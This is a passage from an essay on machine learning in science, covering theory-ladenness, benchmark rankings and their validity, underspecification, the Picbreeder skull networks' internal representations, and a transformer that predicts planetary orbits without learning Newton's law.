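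Hogg and Villar don't conclude that physicists should avoid machine learning. An ontology of nothing but data suits some jobs very well. Someone measuring a faint galaxy has to allow for foreground light and the instrument's quirks, but has no interest in what these consist of. A flexible model that fits whatever pattern they leave in the data can make the conclusion about the galaxy more trustworthy.

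Biases appear when scientists use a model's outputs in further research. Physicists sometimes train a network to imitate a slow simulation with less computation, and Hogg and Villar argue that this amplifies confirmation bias. If the held-out data come from the same simulation, a network can score perfectly while reproducing a mistake in the physics. Hogg and Villar also warn against using a flexible regression (a model that predicts a number) to label a dataset that other researchers will then analyse as a whole.

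A short calculation shows one way in which such labels go wrong. Let Y be a star's true age and X its spectrum. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean age of stars with that spectrum, E[Y|X]. The variance of the true ages splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|X]) + E[Var(Y|X)]

Unless a star's spectrum determines its age exactly, some of the variance in age is left unexplained, so the predicted ages are less spread out than the real ones. If spectra account for 80 per cent of the variance in age, the catalogue of predictions will have only 80 per cent of that variance, and the predicted ages of the oldest stars will tend to be too low. A larger catalogue will have the same defect, even though each prediction is the best available for that star.

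The instrumentalist can fairly reply that estimating the spread of ages is another prediction task, and that the astronomers tested the model on the wrong one. But then held-out accuracy on the original task was not enough, and somebody had to know which other task to test. In this case they would know because they thought of age as a property of stars and the catalogue as an imperfect record of it.

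### Leaving the categories to the data

The computer scientist Richard Sutton made the best-known case against building human categories into AI in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision kept building their own understanding of the subject into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power, search and learning, later overtook those programs. Early vision systems looked for edges or combinations of cylinders, whereas modern networks have little built in beyond convolution and a few similar assumptions, and perform much better. Sutton concluded that researchers should build methods that can discover how to represent space, objects and other agents, instead of trying to specify simple ways of thinking about them.

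This is an argument about ontology, and it has an impressive record. In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2024) attacks a more ambitious idea that often accompanies it, the "theory-free ideal" that science should minimise or eliminate the influence of theory. Andrews counts any prior conception of the thing under study as theory. He finds the ideal in Francis Bacon, in the statistician Karl Pearson, and in recent reports on AI in science. One report, from the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute, describes the standard method as searching a large dataset for patterns while ignoring where the data came from.

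Andrews replies that the data already contain theory. Before recording a measurement, researchers have to assume that the phenomenon exists and can be measured. They also decide whether it is categorical, ordered or quantitative, how much to magnify it or how often to sample it, and what to leave out. A learning algorithm inherits all these decisions.

A second argument concerns learning itself. Andrews cites the "no free lunch" theorems, which rule out a learning rule that works everywhere. Suppose a learner has seen every picture in a collection except two, each of which shows either a frog or a horse. If the four possible labellings of the pair are equally likely, any rule will get one of the two right on average. A learner can beat chance only if some labellings are more likely than others and its inductive bias happens to favour the likelier ones. Andrews admits that the theorems hold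 only in a very artificial setting, but draws the lesson that induction works because of domain-specific biases.

That moral is stronger than the theorems support. They require a learner's bias to suit the problems it meets, but the bias could suit a wide range of problems, and it need not come from an expert in any of them. Sutton's networks kept convolution, a bias of this kind. So the theorems count against learning without assumptions, which Sutton did not propose. Andrews has a better example in AlphaFold 2, a system for predicting the shapes of proteins that Andrews describes as deeply and knowingly theory-laden. It shows that building in theory is compatible with great success, though one case cannot show that building in theory is always necessary.

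Termine, Ratti and Facchini, in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, defend a version of Sutton's premise against what they call the blanket view, that theory is needed everywhere in science. They use "theory" for the laws, vocabulary and background assumptions of the field in which scientists apply a model, and exclude statistical learning theory. They separate the training data from the engine that adjusts a model's parameters. The engine can work the same way whether the data describe patients or pixels, and deep networks construct many of their own features. Termine and colleagues conclude that building a model mostly does not depend on domain theory, although using one in science does. If so, engineers can use the same methods in different sciences with little expert help, and philosophers should ask whether machine learning ought to draw on theory instead of assuming that it must.

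The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since both accept that scientists need theory to use a model. They still disagree about whether scientists need it to build one, but a model built without consulting theory can still have ontological commitments. An engineer who has never read any psychology can download the contest's face images and train a good classifier. Her classifier will still sort faces into Ekman's six emotions plus "neutral", because the people who compiled the dataset sorted them that way.

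The premise therefore holds in a weaker form. Learning removes the need to choose the categories a network uses internally, but someone still has to choose the inputs and targets. This choice is less visible in language models, because they learn mainly by predicting the next fragment of a text and nobody has to draw up a list of labels. But the text is still full of its writers' categories. And if nobody chose the model's internal categories, nobody has checked them except through the model's performance.

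### Rankings that survive a change of data

Benchmarks gained their position partly because AI research had repeatedly failed to deliver what it promised. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, recall that in 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert asked a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. After years of such disappointments, DARPA, the US defence research agency that funded much of this work, needed to know whether the field was making progress. In the late 1980s it adopted the Common Task Framework, which consists of a concrete problem, public training data and a test on unseen data. This let funders see whether programs were improving without first settling what vision or language consists of.

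The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has since tried to explain why this worked. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) begins with the standard complaints that benchmarks narrow research, reward gaming and give a skewed picture of what models can do. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts all of these complaints, along with the ethical ones. Researchers put their test sets on the internet, although according to statistical theory they should have kept them locked away. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning".

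Hardt's explanation is that the ranking of models on a benchmark is much more reliable than their scores. When researchers change the test set, accuracies change, sometimes by a lot, but better models mostly stay ahead of worse ones. The ranking is what matters to someone choosing between two methods.

Image classification provides good evidence for this argument. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) rebuilt the ImageNet test set following the original procedure. Models did 11 to 14 per cent worse on the new pictures, but their ranking held. The size of the drop depended on how the pictures were selected. On one version of the new set, with a model counted as right if the correct label was among its five best guesses, the thirteen leading models lost only 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points and none moved more than one place. The drop was also smaller for recent,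 more accurate models, whereas it should have been largest for the newest ones if years of reusing the old test set had produced models that merely suited it.

In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset the same size as ImageNet but as different from it as they could make it. They trained the main architectures of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the architectures ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

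This result strongly supports the claim that benchmarks track progress in learning methods, but it also limits what we can infer about ontology from the ranking. The networks were trained on ImageNot with new weights, so what carried over was each architecture's ability to learn from whatever data the researchers supplied. Because the order stays the same across such different datasets, it is poor evidence that any one dataset has sensible categories, or that any particular trained network has learned them.

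The ranking of models is less stable for fine comparisons and unusual data. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected improved labels for the ImageNet test pictures, allowing several per picture. Accuracy on the old labels rose closely with accuracy on the new ones among the less accurate half of the models (with a slope of 0.86), but the relationship weakened among the better half. Several models agreed with the new labels more often than the original ImageNet labels did. At that point, some of the answers counted as a model's errors are correct, and trying to raise its score further rewards agreement with the annotators' mistakes.

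*Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) tested models on camera-trap photographs, eye scans, microscope images of cells and pictures of diseased cassava leaves, none of which were scraped from the web. A model's rank on these datasets tracked its average performance on the other real-world datasets more closely than its performance on ImageNet. The paper still calls ImageNet a success in one sense, since most of the innovations that help on it probably help with some real tasks.

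Language models are a harder case because developers train them on huge collections of web text, and evaluators don't know how much of that text is relevant to a given test. A worse model may score higher simply because it trained on more test-relevant material. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that this alone may explain why one family of models seems better than another. In an account of related work, Zhang (2026) reports that across 61 language models and 24 benchmarks, the average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings, measured by Kendall's τ, was 0.52. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, an average of 0.52 means that two benchmarks put roughly one pair in four in opposite orders.

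The proposed remedy is to prepare every model in the same way. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) trained each model a little further on data for a benchmark (fine-tuning) before testing it. Rankings then agreed far more closely, and almost perfectly within some model families. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar result on two sets of maths problems, using a method that needs no extra training data and doesn't change the rankings that already agreed.

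After the common preparation, the table of scores also became simpler. Zhang and colleagues found it was close to "rank one", meaning that a model's score on a benchmark is roughly one number for the model multiplied by one number for the benchmark, sᵢⱼ ≈ uᵢvⱼ. Performance data can establish this pattern without showing whether uᵢ measures a general ability. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) discusses a similar pattern in ordinary benchmark scores and leaves open whether there is such an ability or whether companies just work on every domain at once.

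Fine-tuning also changes what researchers are studying. Zhang and colleagues say their method compares models' potential, whereas the public uses models as their developers release them. Some of Hardt's worries about language models would remain even if models could be compared perfectly on each task. Combining many tasks into one ranking is like combining votes, and adding a few weak models to a popular benchmark can change the order of the top models.

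### Reading more into a score

A ranking on one dataset supports modest conclusions. To draw larger ones, Freiesleben and Zezulka argue, researchers need further assumptions, which they should state and defend. They write this as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is the assumptions and I is the inference. They draw on the theory of validity in psychological testing, but locate validity in the inference that someone makes from a score and not in the test itself. They divide ambitious inferences into five kinds of step, each with its own conditions.

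| Inference | What it concludes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The score or rank holds for new data from the same source | The test data are independent of the model, drawn independently from one distribution, and numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It holds on other relevant benchmarks | Performance is robust across related problems and data; scores are informative across metrics |
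| Conceptualisation | It holds for the task itself | The learning problem describes the task; the data represent its classes; the metric reflects success |
| Predictability | The best score is the best that anyone could achieve | The models are diverse and the data sufficient; the relevant features have been measured |
| Decision | The score justifies a course of action | The decision rule reflects what is useful, is fair to different groups and has no harmful wider effects |

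On ImageNet, the evidence for generalisation is fairly good. Extrapolation works for model rankings but not for accuracies, which can drop sharply after small changes to the pictures. Ontology enters through conceptualisation. The organisers picked most of the 1,000 classes at random from more than 5,000 and later added 90 breeds of dog to make the contest harder. About a fifth of the pictures have several plausible labels, but ImageNet treats each picture as having only one.

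To compensate, the contest allowed five guesses, but this can give odd results. Freiesleben and Zezulka imagine a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer". A model that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full marks. A model that guesses standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign and Irish terrier gets none, though all its guesses would be reasonable if the picture showed a dog sitting in a street. The second model appears to identify what is in the picture better, yet it scores lower.

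Freiesleben and Zezulka criticize ImageNet's categories less than Raji and colleagues did. They treat WordNet as a widely accepted ontological basis, while noting the bias in the selection. They still conclude that ImageNet accuracies are poor evidence of how well models classify images in general, though they consider ImageNet rankings good evidence of engineering progress.

Their other case comes from sociology. The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 used a survey that had followed more than 4,200 American families, many of them poor and headed by unmarried parents, for 15 years. Entrants tried to predict six outcomes for the children at 15, such as school grades and whether the household had suffered material hardship. Organisers scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Among 160 submissions, the best scores were 0.23 for material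 hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for whether a parent had lost a job.

When researchers repeatedly resampled the test data, the top-ranked entry for predicting grades changed more than half the time. This instability mattered little for the question at hand, because all the entries had predicted poorly. Do these poor predictions mean that life outcomes are unpredictable?

The contest used squared error, and squared error has a useful property. If f is any model and f\* is the best possible model given the recorded features X, then

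E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(f\*(X) − f(X))²] + E[Var(Y|X)]

Better modelling can reduce the first term on the right to zero, but it cannot reduce the second, which would have been smaller if sociologists had recorded another relevant feature in the survey. A low score may therefore come from weak models, missing features or real chance, and we cannot determine which from the score alone. The number of entrants makes weak modelling a less likely cause, though 4,242 families is a small sample for 12,942 features.

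Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the children and their families, concentrating on teenagers whose grades the models had predicted badly. One girl had done better than predicted because of a strong network of people outside her immediate family. The survey did not record such networks, and because every entrant used it, comparing their models could never have exposed the gap, however many people had entered. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude only that predictions from the data typically available are likely to be poor, especially for young and marginalised people. They reject the claim that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable.

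This partly supports the case for performance testing. The survey's ontology left out something that mattered, and the predictions were worse as a result. Although the interviewers had to talk to people to discover what was missing, the poor predictions had already indicated a problem, and the interviewers used them to choose whom to visit.

### The premise that carries the rest

The claim that every fault which matters will show up in performance needs a more exact statement. Call a representational fault any mismatch between a model's commitments and its domain. The model might merge two kinds that differ, for example, or rely on something that merely accompanies the kind it is supposed to detect. Write R(f; P, ℓ) for the expected error of model f on cases from a distribution P under a metric ℓ. Then the premise is:

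If a model f has a representational fault that matters, and g is a model like f but without the fault, then R(f; P, ℓ) > R(g; P, ℓ) for some P and ℓ relevant to some use of f.

Whether the premise is true depends on what "matters" means. If a fault matters only when it makes some output worse in some use, the premise is true by definition, but this doesn't ensure that anyone will discover the fault before it does harm. If a fault can also matter because it obstructs understanding, the premise is false. The hundreds of pages that replaced Newton's law would predict the planets perfectly but would not give Newton the understanding he wanted.

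The argument needs a version between these two, in which evaluators can find the harmful faults with tests they could realistically run beforehand. This version doesn't follow from the exact statement, because even if each fault has a test that would reveal it, there may be no practical set of tests that reveals them all.

Evaluators also have to think of the right test. A photograph of a frog in a field will expose a classifier that relies on ponds to recognize frogs, but someone has to suspect this first, and that suspicion is already a hypothesis about what the network distinguishes. Exposing other faults, such as a label that covers two different states, requires new labels as well as new pictures.

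Defenders reasonably reply that people who examine a network's internals must also know what to look for, and usually confirm their suspicions by checking whether behaviour changes. They add that a fault that could never change a tool's output is hardly a fault. Performance tests are also easier to run, and a widely used model is applied in more situations in a week than an interpretability team could study in a year.

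The other premises depend on the claim that testing can catch every harmful fault. Even a strict instrumentalist wants predictions to be right next year, so if good test scores can hide a fault that will make them wrong, she has a practical reason to look further. Researchers who let the network learn its categories from data rely on performance to reveal bad ones. Rankings show which of two models does better, but they don't reveal a fault that both share. If testing does catch every harmful fault, most of the objections lose their force. Evaluators would catch the narrow spread of ages in the star catalogue, and any theory implicit in a dataset would either be harmless or be detected through testing.

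The argument assumes that if two networks match on every test their developers could reasonably run, no difference in what they distinguish internally will make them behave differently in use. Whether this is true is partly an empirical question about trained networks.

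## Models that perform alike and differ inside

Two experiments test this assumption. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two neural networks that draw the same picture of a skull and finds very different calculations inside them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a network trained to predict the orbits of planets did so almost perfectly but showed no sign of relying on anything like the law of gravity. A wider range of performance tests exposes the orbit network's shortcoming, but it is much less clear that any such test could tell the two skull networks apart.

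### Many models for one set of data

Philosophers of science say that evidence underdetermines a theory when a rival theory fits the evidence equally well. In mild cases, the rivals disagree about something nobody has checked yet, so further observations can decide between them. In the severe case, they agree about everything anyone could observe.

Mild cases of this are common in machine learning. Breiman's paper on the two cultures of statistics argued for judging models by their predictions, but it is also a standard reference for the Rashomon effect, in which many different models predict the same data about equally well. The effect is named after a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues later examined the problem at length in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022). They call a training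 procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data, and they warn that such models may behave quite differently in use.

Researchers look for these differences with stress tests, which are sets of cases chosen to distinguish models that perform alike on ordinary held-out data. The photograph of a frog in a field is a simple example of such a case.

More behaviour therefore solves the mild problem. For the severe one, consider two very small networks:

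f(x) = w·|x|, with w = 1

g(x) = u·max(0, x) + v·max(0, −x), with u = v = 1

The models f and g give the same output for every number x, but they respond differently to changes in their weights. Raising w to 1.5 leaves f symmetric about zero, because the symmetry is built into its only unit. Raising u to 1.5 makes g climb faster on the right than on the left, because g is symmetric only while two separate weights happen to be equal.

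Many internal differences are trivial. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with their weights, changes nothing of interest. The difference between f and g seems more important, and the skull experiment is about the same difference on a larger scale.

### Two networks, one skull

Picbreeder was a website, launched in 2008, where people bred pictures. A small neural network drew each picture. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the parents of the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then altered the parent networks' weights at random and occasionally added a neuron or a connection. Visitors could publish a result for others to continue from, and one line of descent produced a picture of a skull.

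The networks take a pixel's x and y coordinates (each between −1 and 1), its distance from the centre and a constant as input, and return the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running a network on every pixel draws the picture, which therefore shows the network's output for every input inside the frame. Researchers also map what each hidden neuron computes by recording its activation at every pixel and colouring the values from low to high. Nobody can map a language model this completely, because it has far too many possible inputs.

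Kumar and colleagues wanted a second network that had learned to draw the same skull by gradient descent. Gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts on the evolved network's irregular wiring, so they rewrote that network as an ordinary layered one that performs exactly the same calculation. They then replaced the weights with random ones and trained the network for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull's colours on a 256 by 256 pixel grid, which produced a skull that looks identical to the original.

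The two networks' neuron maps differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists to the end. Separate neurons correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth, and the whole network has only 24 distinct maps. In the network trained by gradient descent, symmetry is missing from all 12 layers before the output. Its maps show fine, irregular patterns, and many look nothing like a skull. The symmetric picture emerges only when the last layer combines them.

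The trained network could have been orderly, since it had the same types of neuron as the evolved one. Some of these neurons apply the Gaussian function 2e^(−x²) − 1, which has the same value at x and −x. If a neuron applies this function to the horizontal coordinate alone, its output is symmetric, and so is anything computed from that output and the vertical coordinate. Gradient descent could also have reached the evolved network's weights.

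The second piece of evidence comes from weight sweeps, in which Kumar and colleagues vary one weight over a range of values and redraw the picture each time. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, sweeps distort the skull in ways that have no clear meaning and nearly always break its symmetry. The researchers chose the published examples to show both networks at their best and also released the complete set. They found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple. A single weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem around the top of the fruit, whereas one in the trained network changes the stem's colour along with the background.

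Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's condition "fractured entangled representation" and its opposite "unified factored representation". The trained network's representation is fractured because it encodes one regularity, such as the likeness of the two halves, several times in separate places. It is entangled because things that could vary independently, such as an apple's stem and the background, depend on the same weights. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce fracture and entanglement, possibly in large models too, and that this makes models worse at generalising, at creative work and at learning new things later.

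### Whether the disorder depends on the point of view

An obvious objection is that individual neurons may be the wrong place to look. If a is the list of activations in a layer and W the matrix of weights leading to the next layer, then for any rotation R

W·a = (W·Rᵀ)(R·a)

The rotated activations R·a therefore describe the same calculation just as well. A network could have one direction for "eyes" and another for "mouth", each spread over many neurons, and each neuron's map would then look jumbled.

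Kumar and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they redrew the maps along each layer's principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most. The trained skull network looked slightly more organised, but still far less organised than the evolved one. Second, they swept a column of a weight matrix in a random direction, which amounts to sweeping a single weight after a random rotation. The evolved network still produced recognisable, symmetric variations, while the trained one still produced meaningless distortions.

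The check makes a simple rotation an unlikely explanation but does not rule out every alternative. Random directions would usually miss a handful of meaningful ones, and neither method would detect a code that is curved rather than straight. The comparison is still some evidence, because the evolved network passed the same random test. Another control removed the unusual mixture of neuron types. Networks built only from ReLU units, the standard type that computes max(0, x), also developed erratic patterns, which cancelled out at the output.

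A more serious limitation is that all three pictures came from Picbreeder, so an orderly network was already known to exist for each. The experiment shows that gradient descent missed an available orderly solution, but not how often such solutions exist for photographs or text. Kumar and colleagues also judged order largely by looking at the maps, not with a numerical measure of fracture.

### Whether gradient descent has to produce it

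Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order in which a network acquires its regularities matters most. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, long before anything looked like a skull, and later generations built on it. Gradient descent instead trained the network directly on the finished picture. The use of NEAT probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because a 2011 experiment used it to evolve networks with Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without people selecting images along the way, and the resulting networks were considerably more bloated than the originals.

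Later studies suggest that gradient descent can do better. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, repeated the butterfly experiment and again found irregular maps after ordinary training. They then added a second network, a "unified factored organizer", which squeezes the first network's activations through a bottleneck of two to four numbers and tries to reconstruct them. The main network now had two things to minimise:

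total loss = task loss + λ × reconstruction error

λ sets how much the second term counts. A network trained this way must draw the butterfly using activations simple enough to compress. In successful runs, the neuron maps were more symmetric and followed the butterfly's main shapes, although the results varied with the random starting weights and the butterfly's small body came out slightly less accurate.

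This weakens any claim that gradient descent cannot find orderly solutions, but supports the narrower point that a standard loss does not require them. Sheppard and colleagues call such losses "underspecified" because they require a network to fit the data but not to fit it in a regular way.

They also tested whether regular activations help a network learn. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to do division modulo 97 using half of the 9,312 possible problems. Networks often memorise the training problems in such tasks quickly, but start solving the unseen ones much later and rather suddenly. The usual method took a median of 98,000 training steps to reach 99 per cent accuracy on the unseen problems, and the fastest version with an organizer took 8,000. However, an organizer with fixed random weights, which had learned nothing about regularity,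 reduced the figure to 33,000 in one set-up, so at least some of the benefit may come from forcing activations into fewer dimensions.

Architecture also seems to affect a network's internal structure. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) compares dense networks, pruned networks and networks of different depths with the Picbreeder skull, butterfly and apple. It reports that cleanly separated features and reusable circuits emerge only within a narrow range of depth and connectivity.

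In a third follow-up, *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) replaced Picbreeder's human visitors with AI models. They then swept the weights of a skull network that had evolved this way. The picture changed fairly smoothly and mostly still looked like a skull, but changing a single weight never neatly opened the mouth or closed an eye. Earle and colleagues note that their skull was cruder than the original one, and that evolution with growing wiring differs from gradient descent on fixed wiring in more than one way. Their paper and Sheppard and colleagues' paper both share authors with the original paper, so neither is an independent replication.

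### A transformer that predicts orbits

The two skull networks behave the same way but differ internally. Vafa and colleagues took a single network that performed excellently on one task and asked what it would do on others.

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and could predict them very accurately. Newton explained them with forces, which also applied to problems that Kepler's ellipses did not cover. A network that predicts orbits might resemble either account.

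Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and wrote each one as a sequence of positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, so that every position became a pair of discrete symbols, or tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next token. Its predictions for solar systems it had not seen had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets had not moved.

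To find out whether the network had learned anything like Newton's mechanics, the researchers gave it a little further training on a new task, predicting the force on a planet. Newton's law gives the size of the force between two bodies of mass m₁ and m₂ at a distance r as

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The researchers first gave the network the true force at 1 per cent of the observations of our own solar system. It predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on force sizes from about 10,000 simulated systems and took five random samples of its predictions, which they called galaxies. They applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, to each sample.

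| Sample | Formula that best fitted the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) · 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these resembles the true law, and three of them leave out distance. For comparison, the researchers fitted a simple predictor with direct access to the true masses, positions and velocities. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples.

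Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample, which goes a little further than the table supports. All five samples came from the same test set and the same trained network, so the formula may differ between them only because the regression was fitting noise. It is safer to conclude that the network's force predictions follow no simple law, and certainly not Newton's.

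### The inductive bias probe

Poor force predictions could be specific to one task, so Vafa and colleagues devised a more general test called an inductive bias probe. It examines how a model extrapolates from small amounts of data, on the principle that a model that has learned the underlying states should generalise in terms of them.

The researcher first proposes a world model, consisting of a set of states Φ and a rule φ that assigns each input x a state φ(x). For a board game, the input is the list of moves so far and the state is the position on the board. The researcher then creates many small datasets D in which the output depends only on the state, trains the model briefly on each, and records its predictions m̂_D(x) for other inputs. States missing from a dataset have no correct output, so the researcher checks which inputs receive the same prediction.

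For a finite set of states and outputs of 0 or 1, two numbers summarise the result. Write 1(y, y′) for a function that equals 1 if y and y′ are the same and 0 otherwise. The inductive bias towards respecting state is

R-IB = E[1(m̂_D(Xᵢ), m̂_D(Xⱼ)) | φ(Xᵢ) = φ(Xⱼ)]

This is the average agreement between predictions for two inputs in the same state. The inductive bias towards distinguishing state is

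D-IB = 1 − E[1(m̂_D(Xᵢ), m̂_D(Xⱼ)) | φ(Xᵢ) ≠ φ(Xⱼ)]

D-IB is the average disagreement between predictions for inputs in different states, so it is low if the model merges states that differ. R-IB is low if the model splits states that belong together.

In a small example, a counter starts at position 1 on a line with two positions. The inputs "stay" and "right, left" leave it at position 1, while "right" and "right, stay" leave it at position 2. Each dataset gives labels for "stay" and "right", and the model has to extend them to all four inputs. A model that ignores position and uses only whether a sequence contains the word "right" will give "right, left" the label for position 2.

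| Labels for positions 1 and 2 | Predictions for "stay"; "right, left"; "right"; "right, stay" | Same-state pairs that agree | Different-state pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0; 0; 0; 0 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| 0 and 1 | 0; 1; 1; 1 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| 1 and 0 | 1; 0; 0; 0 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| 1 and 1 | 1; 1; 1; 1 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |

Among pairs of different inputs, same-state pairs agree in 6 of 8 cases, so R-IB = 0.75. Different-state pairs agree in 12 of 16 cases, so D-IB = 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

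A model that tracked the counter's position would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.5, the best possible here, because half of the datasets give both positions the same label. A model that always answered 0 would also have an R-IB of 1, but its D-IB would be 0, so telling these models apart requires both scores. Vafa and colleagues rescaled the scores in their published results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

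The test for orbits is more general because orbits have continuous states. It measures how well the prediction for one input can be guessed from that for another, and compares the result with that of a reference model that has access to the true state. Across 100 small datasets, the orbit network often made similar predictions for planets in very different states and different predictions for planets in very similar states.

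### Positions on a line and boards in Othello

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to five architectures on two simpler problems. One was a longer version of the counter, with up to five positions. The other was Othello, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 64-square board. The architectures included RNNs and LSTMs, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a memory as they go, and Mamba and Mamba-2, newer designs that also carry a state forward. After the models were trained on legal sequences, each one's top prediction was a legal move at least 99 per cent of the time.

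The researchers then ran the probe on each trained model and on an untrained model with the same architecture and random starting weights. The untrained model's score shows how much of a score comes from the architecture and the probe's own training. Each cell below gives the untrained model's score first, then the trained model's.

| Model | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
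|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.346 → 0.574 | 0.749 → 0.803 | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.456 → 0.782 | 0.718 → 0.921 | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.268 → 0.483 | 0.742 → 0.677 | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.260 → 0.571 | 0.771 → 0.866 | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244 → 0.617 | 0.785 → 0.864 | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 |

On the line with five positions, training on move sequences raised R-IB for every model and D-IB for all except the transformer, which was also the weakest of the trained models. Scores were higher on shorter lines. In Othello, most models became better at treating equivalent sequences alike after training, but all five became worse at telling different boards apart.

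One plausible explanation, from Vafa and colleagues, is that a model trained to predict legal moves may group boards by which moves are legal next, since different boards can allow exactly the same moves. To test this, they split D-IB by whether the two boards in a pair had the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.458 when they did and 0.625 when they didn't, and the other four models showed the same pattern. A model they trained to reconstruct whole boards often got the board wrong but its legal moves right.

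When these models generalise, they seem to group positions by the moves allowed more readily than by the pieces on the board. These categories are coarser than a player's, but understandable given what the models were trained to do. The finding concerns only what the models use when they extrapolate, not everything they contain, so it is compatible with the considerable success other researchers have had in reading Othello boards from a network's activations.

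The paper's results do not establish its practical claim, that the probe predicts which models will be useful on other tasks. Vafa and colleagues tested the models on three new tasks that depend on the board, such as saying which colour has more pieces, and report that models with better probe scores did better. They give correlations with accuracy of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, but omit the signs. Recomputing them from the published scores, using the ratio the paper describes, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), gives the same sizes, but all three are negative. The main reason is the untrained RNN, which has by far the highest ratio, at 22.8, and is among the worst at the new tasks. Training on move sequences improved every architecture on all three tasks, and the transformer's accuracy at counting pieces rose from 75 to 96 per cent even though its D-IB had fallen.

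### What the probe depends on

A low score on the probe can have several causes besides a missing world model, including the format of the data. Each interval in the orbit experiment was about 0.014 astronomical units wide, or roughly two million kilometres. The Earth covers about eight intervals in a week, and the Sun's gravity changes that weekly displacement by about one interval. For a planet at Neptune's distance, the weekly change is about a thousandth of an interval. The network can accumulate evidence over many steps, and half of the sequences used six-month steps, in which the effect on Neptune is most of an interval. But force is still much harder to infer from these tokens than position is, and the comparison predictor did not have to infer it because the researchers supplied the true state. The researchers also tried continuous coordinates, which worked less well for the original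 task.

A light planet's mass affects the force on it but hardly affects its path around a heavy star, so no network could work out the mass from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two labelled observations from every test orbit, so that the network could in principle infer whatever stays constant. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses affect the motion. Its force predictions were still wrong (the best-fitting formula was F ∝ m₁/eʳ), so missing information cannot explain the whole failure.

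The scores also depend on how the probe is trained. With 10 examples per dataset, the Othello transformer had an R-IB of 0.862 and a D-IB of 0.363. With 500 examples, these became 0.578 and 0.853. Comparisons between models therefore make sense only if the models are adapted in the same way. The Othello test also uses random labels, so a model that represented the board perfectly would score lower on D-IB if it tended to predict similar labels for similar boards, even though that tendency is sensible.

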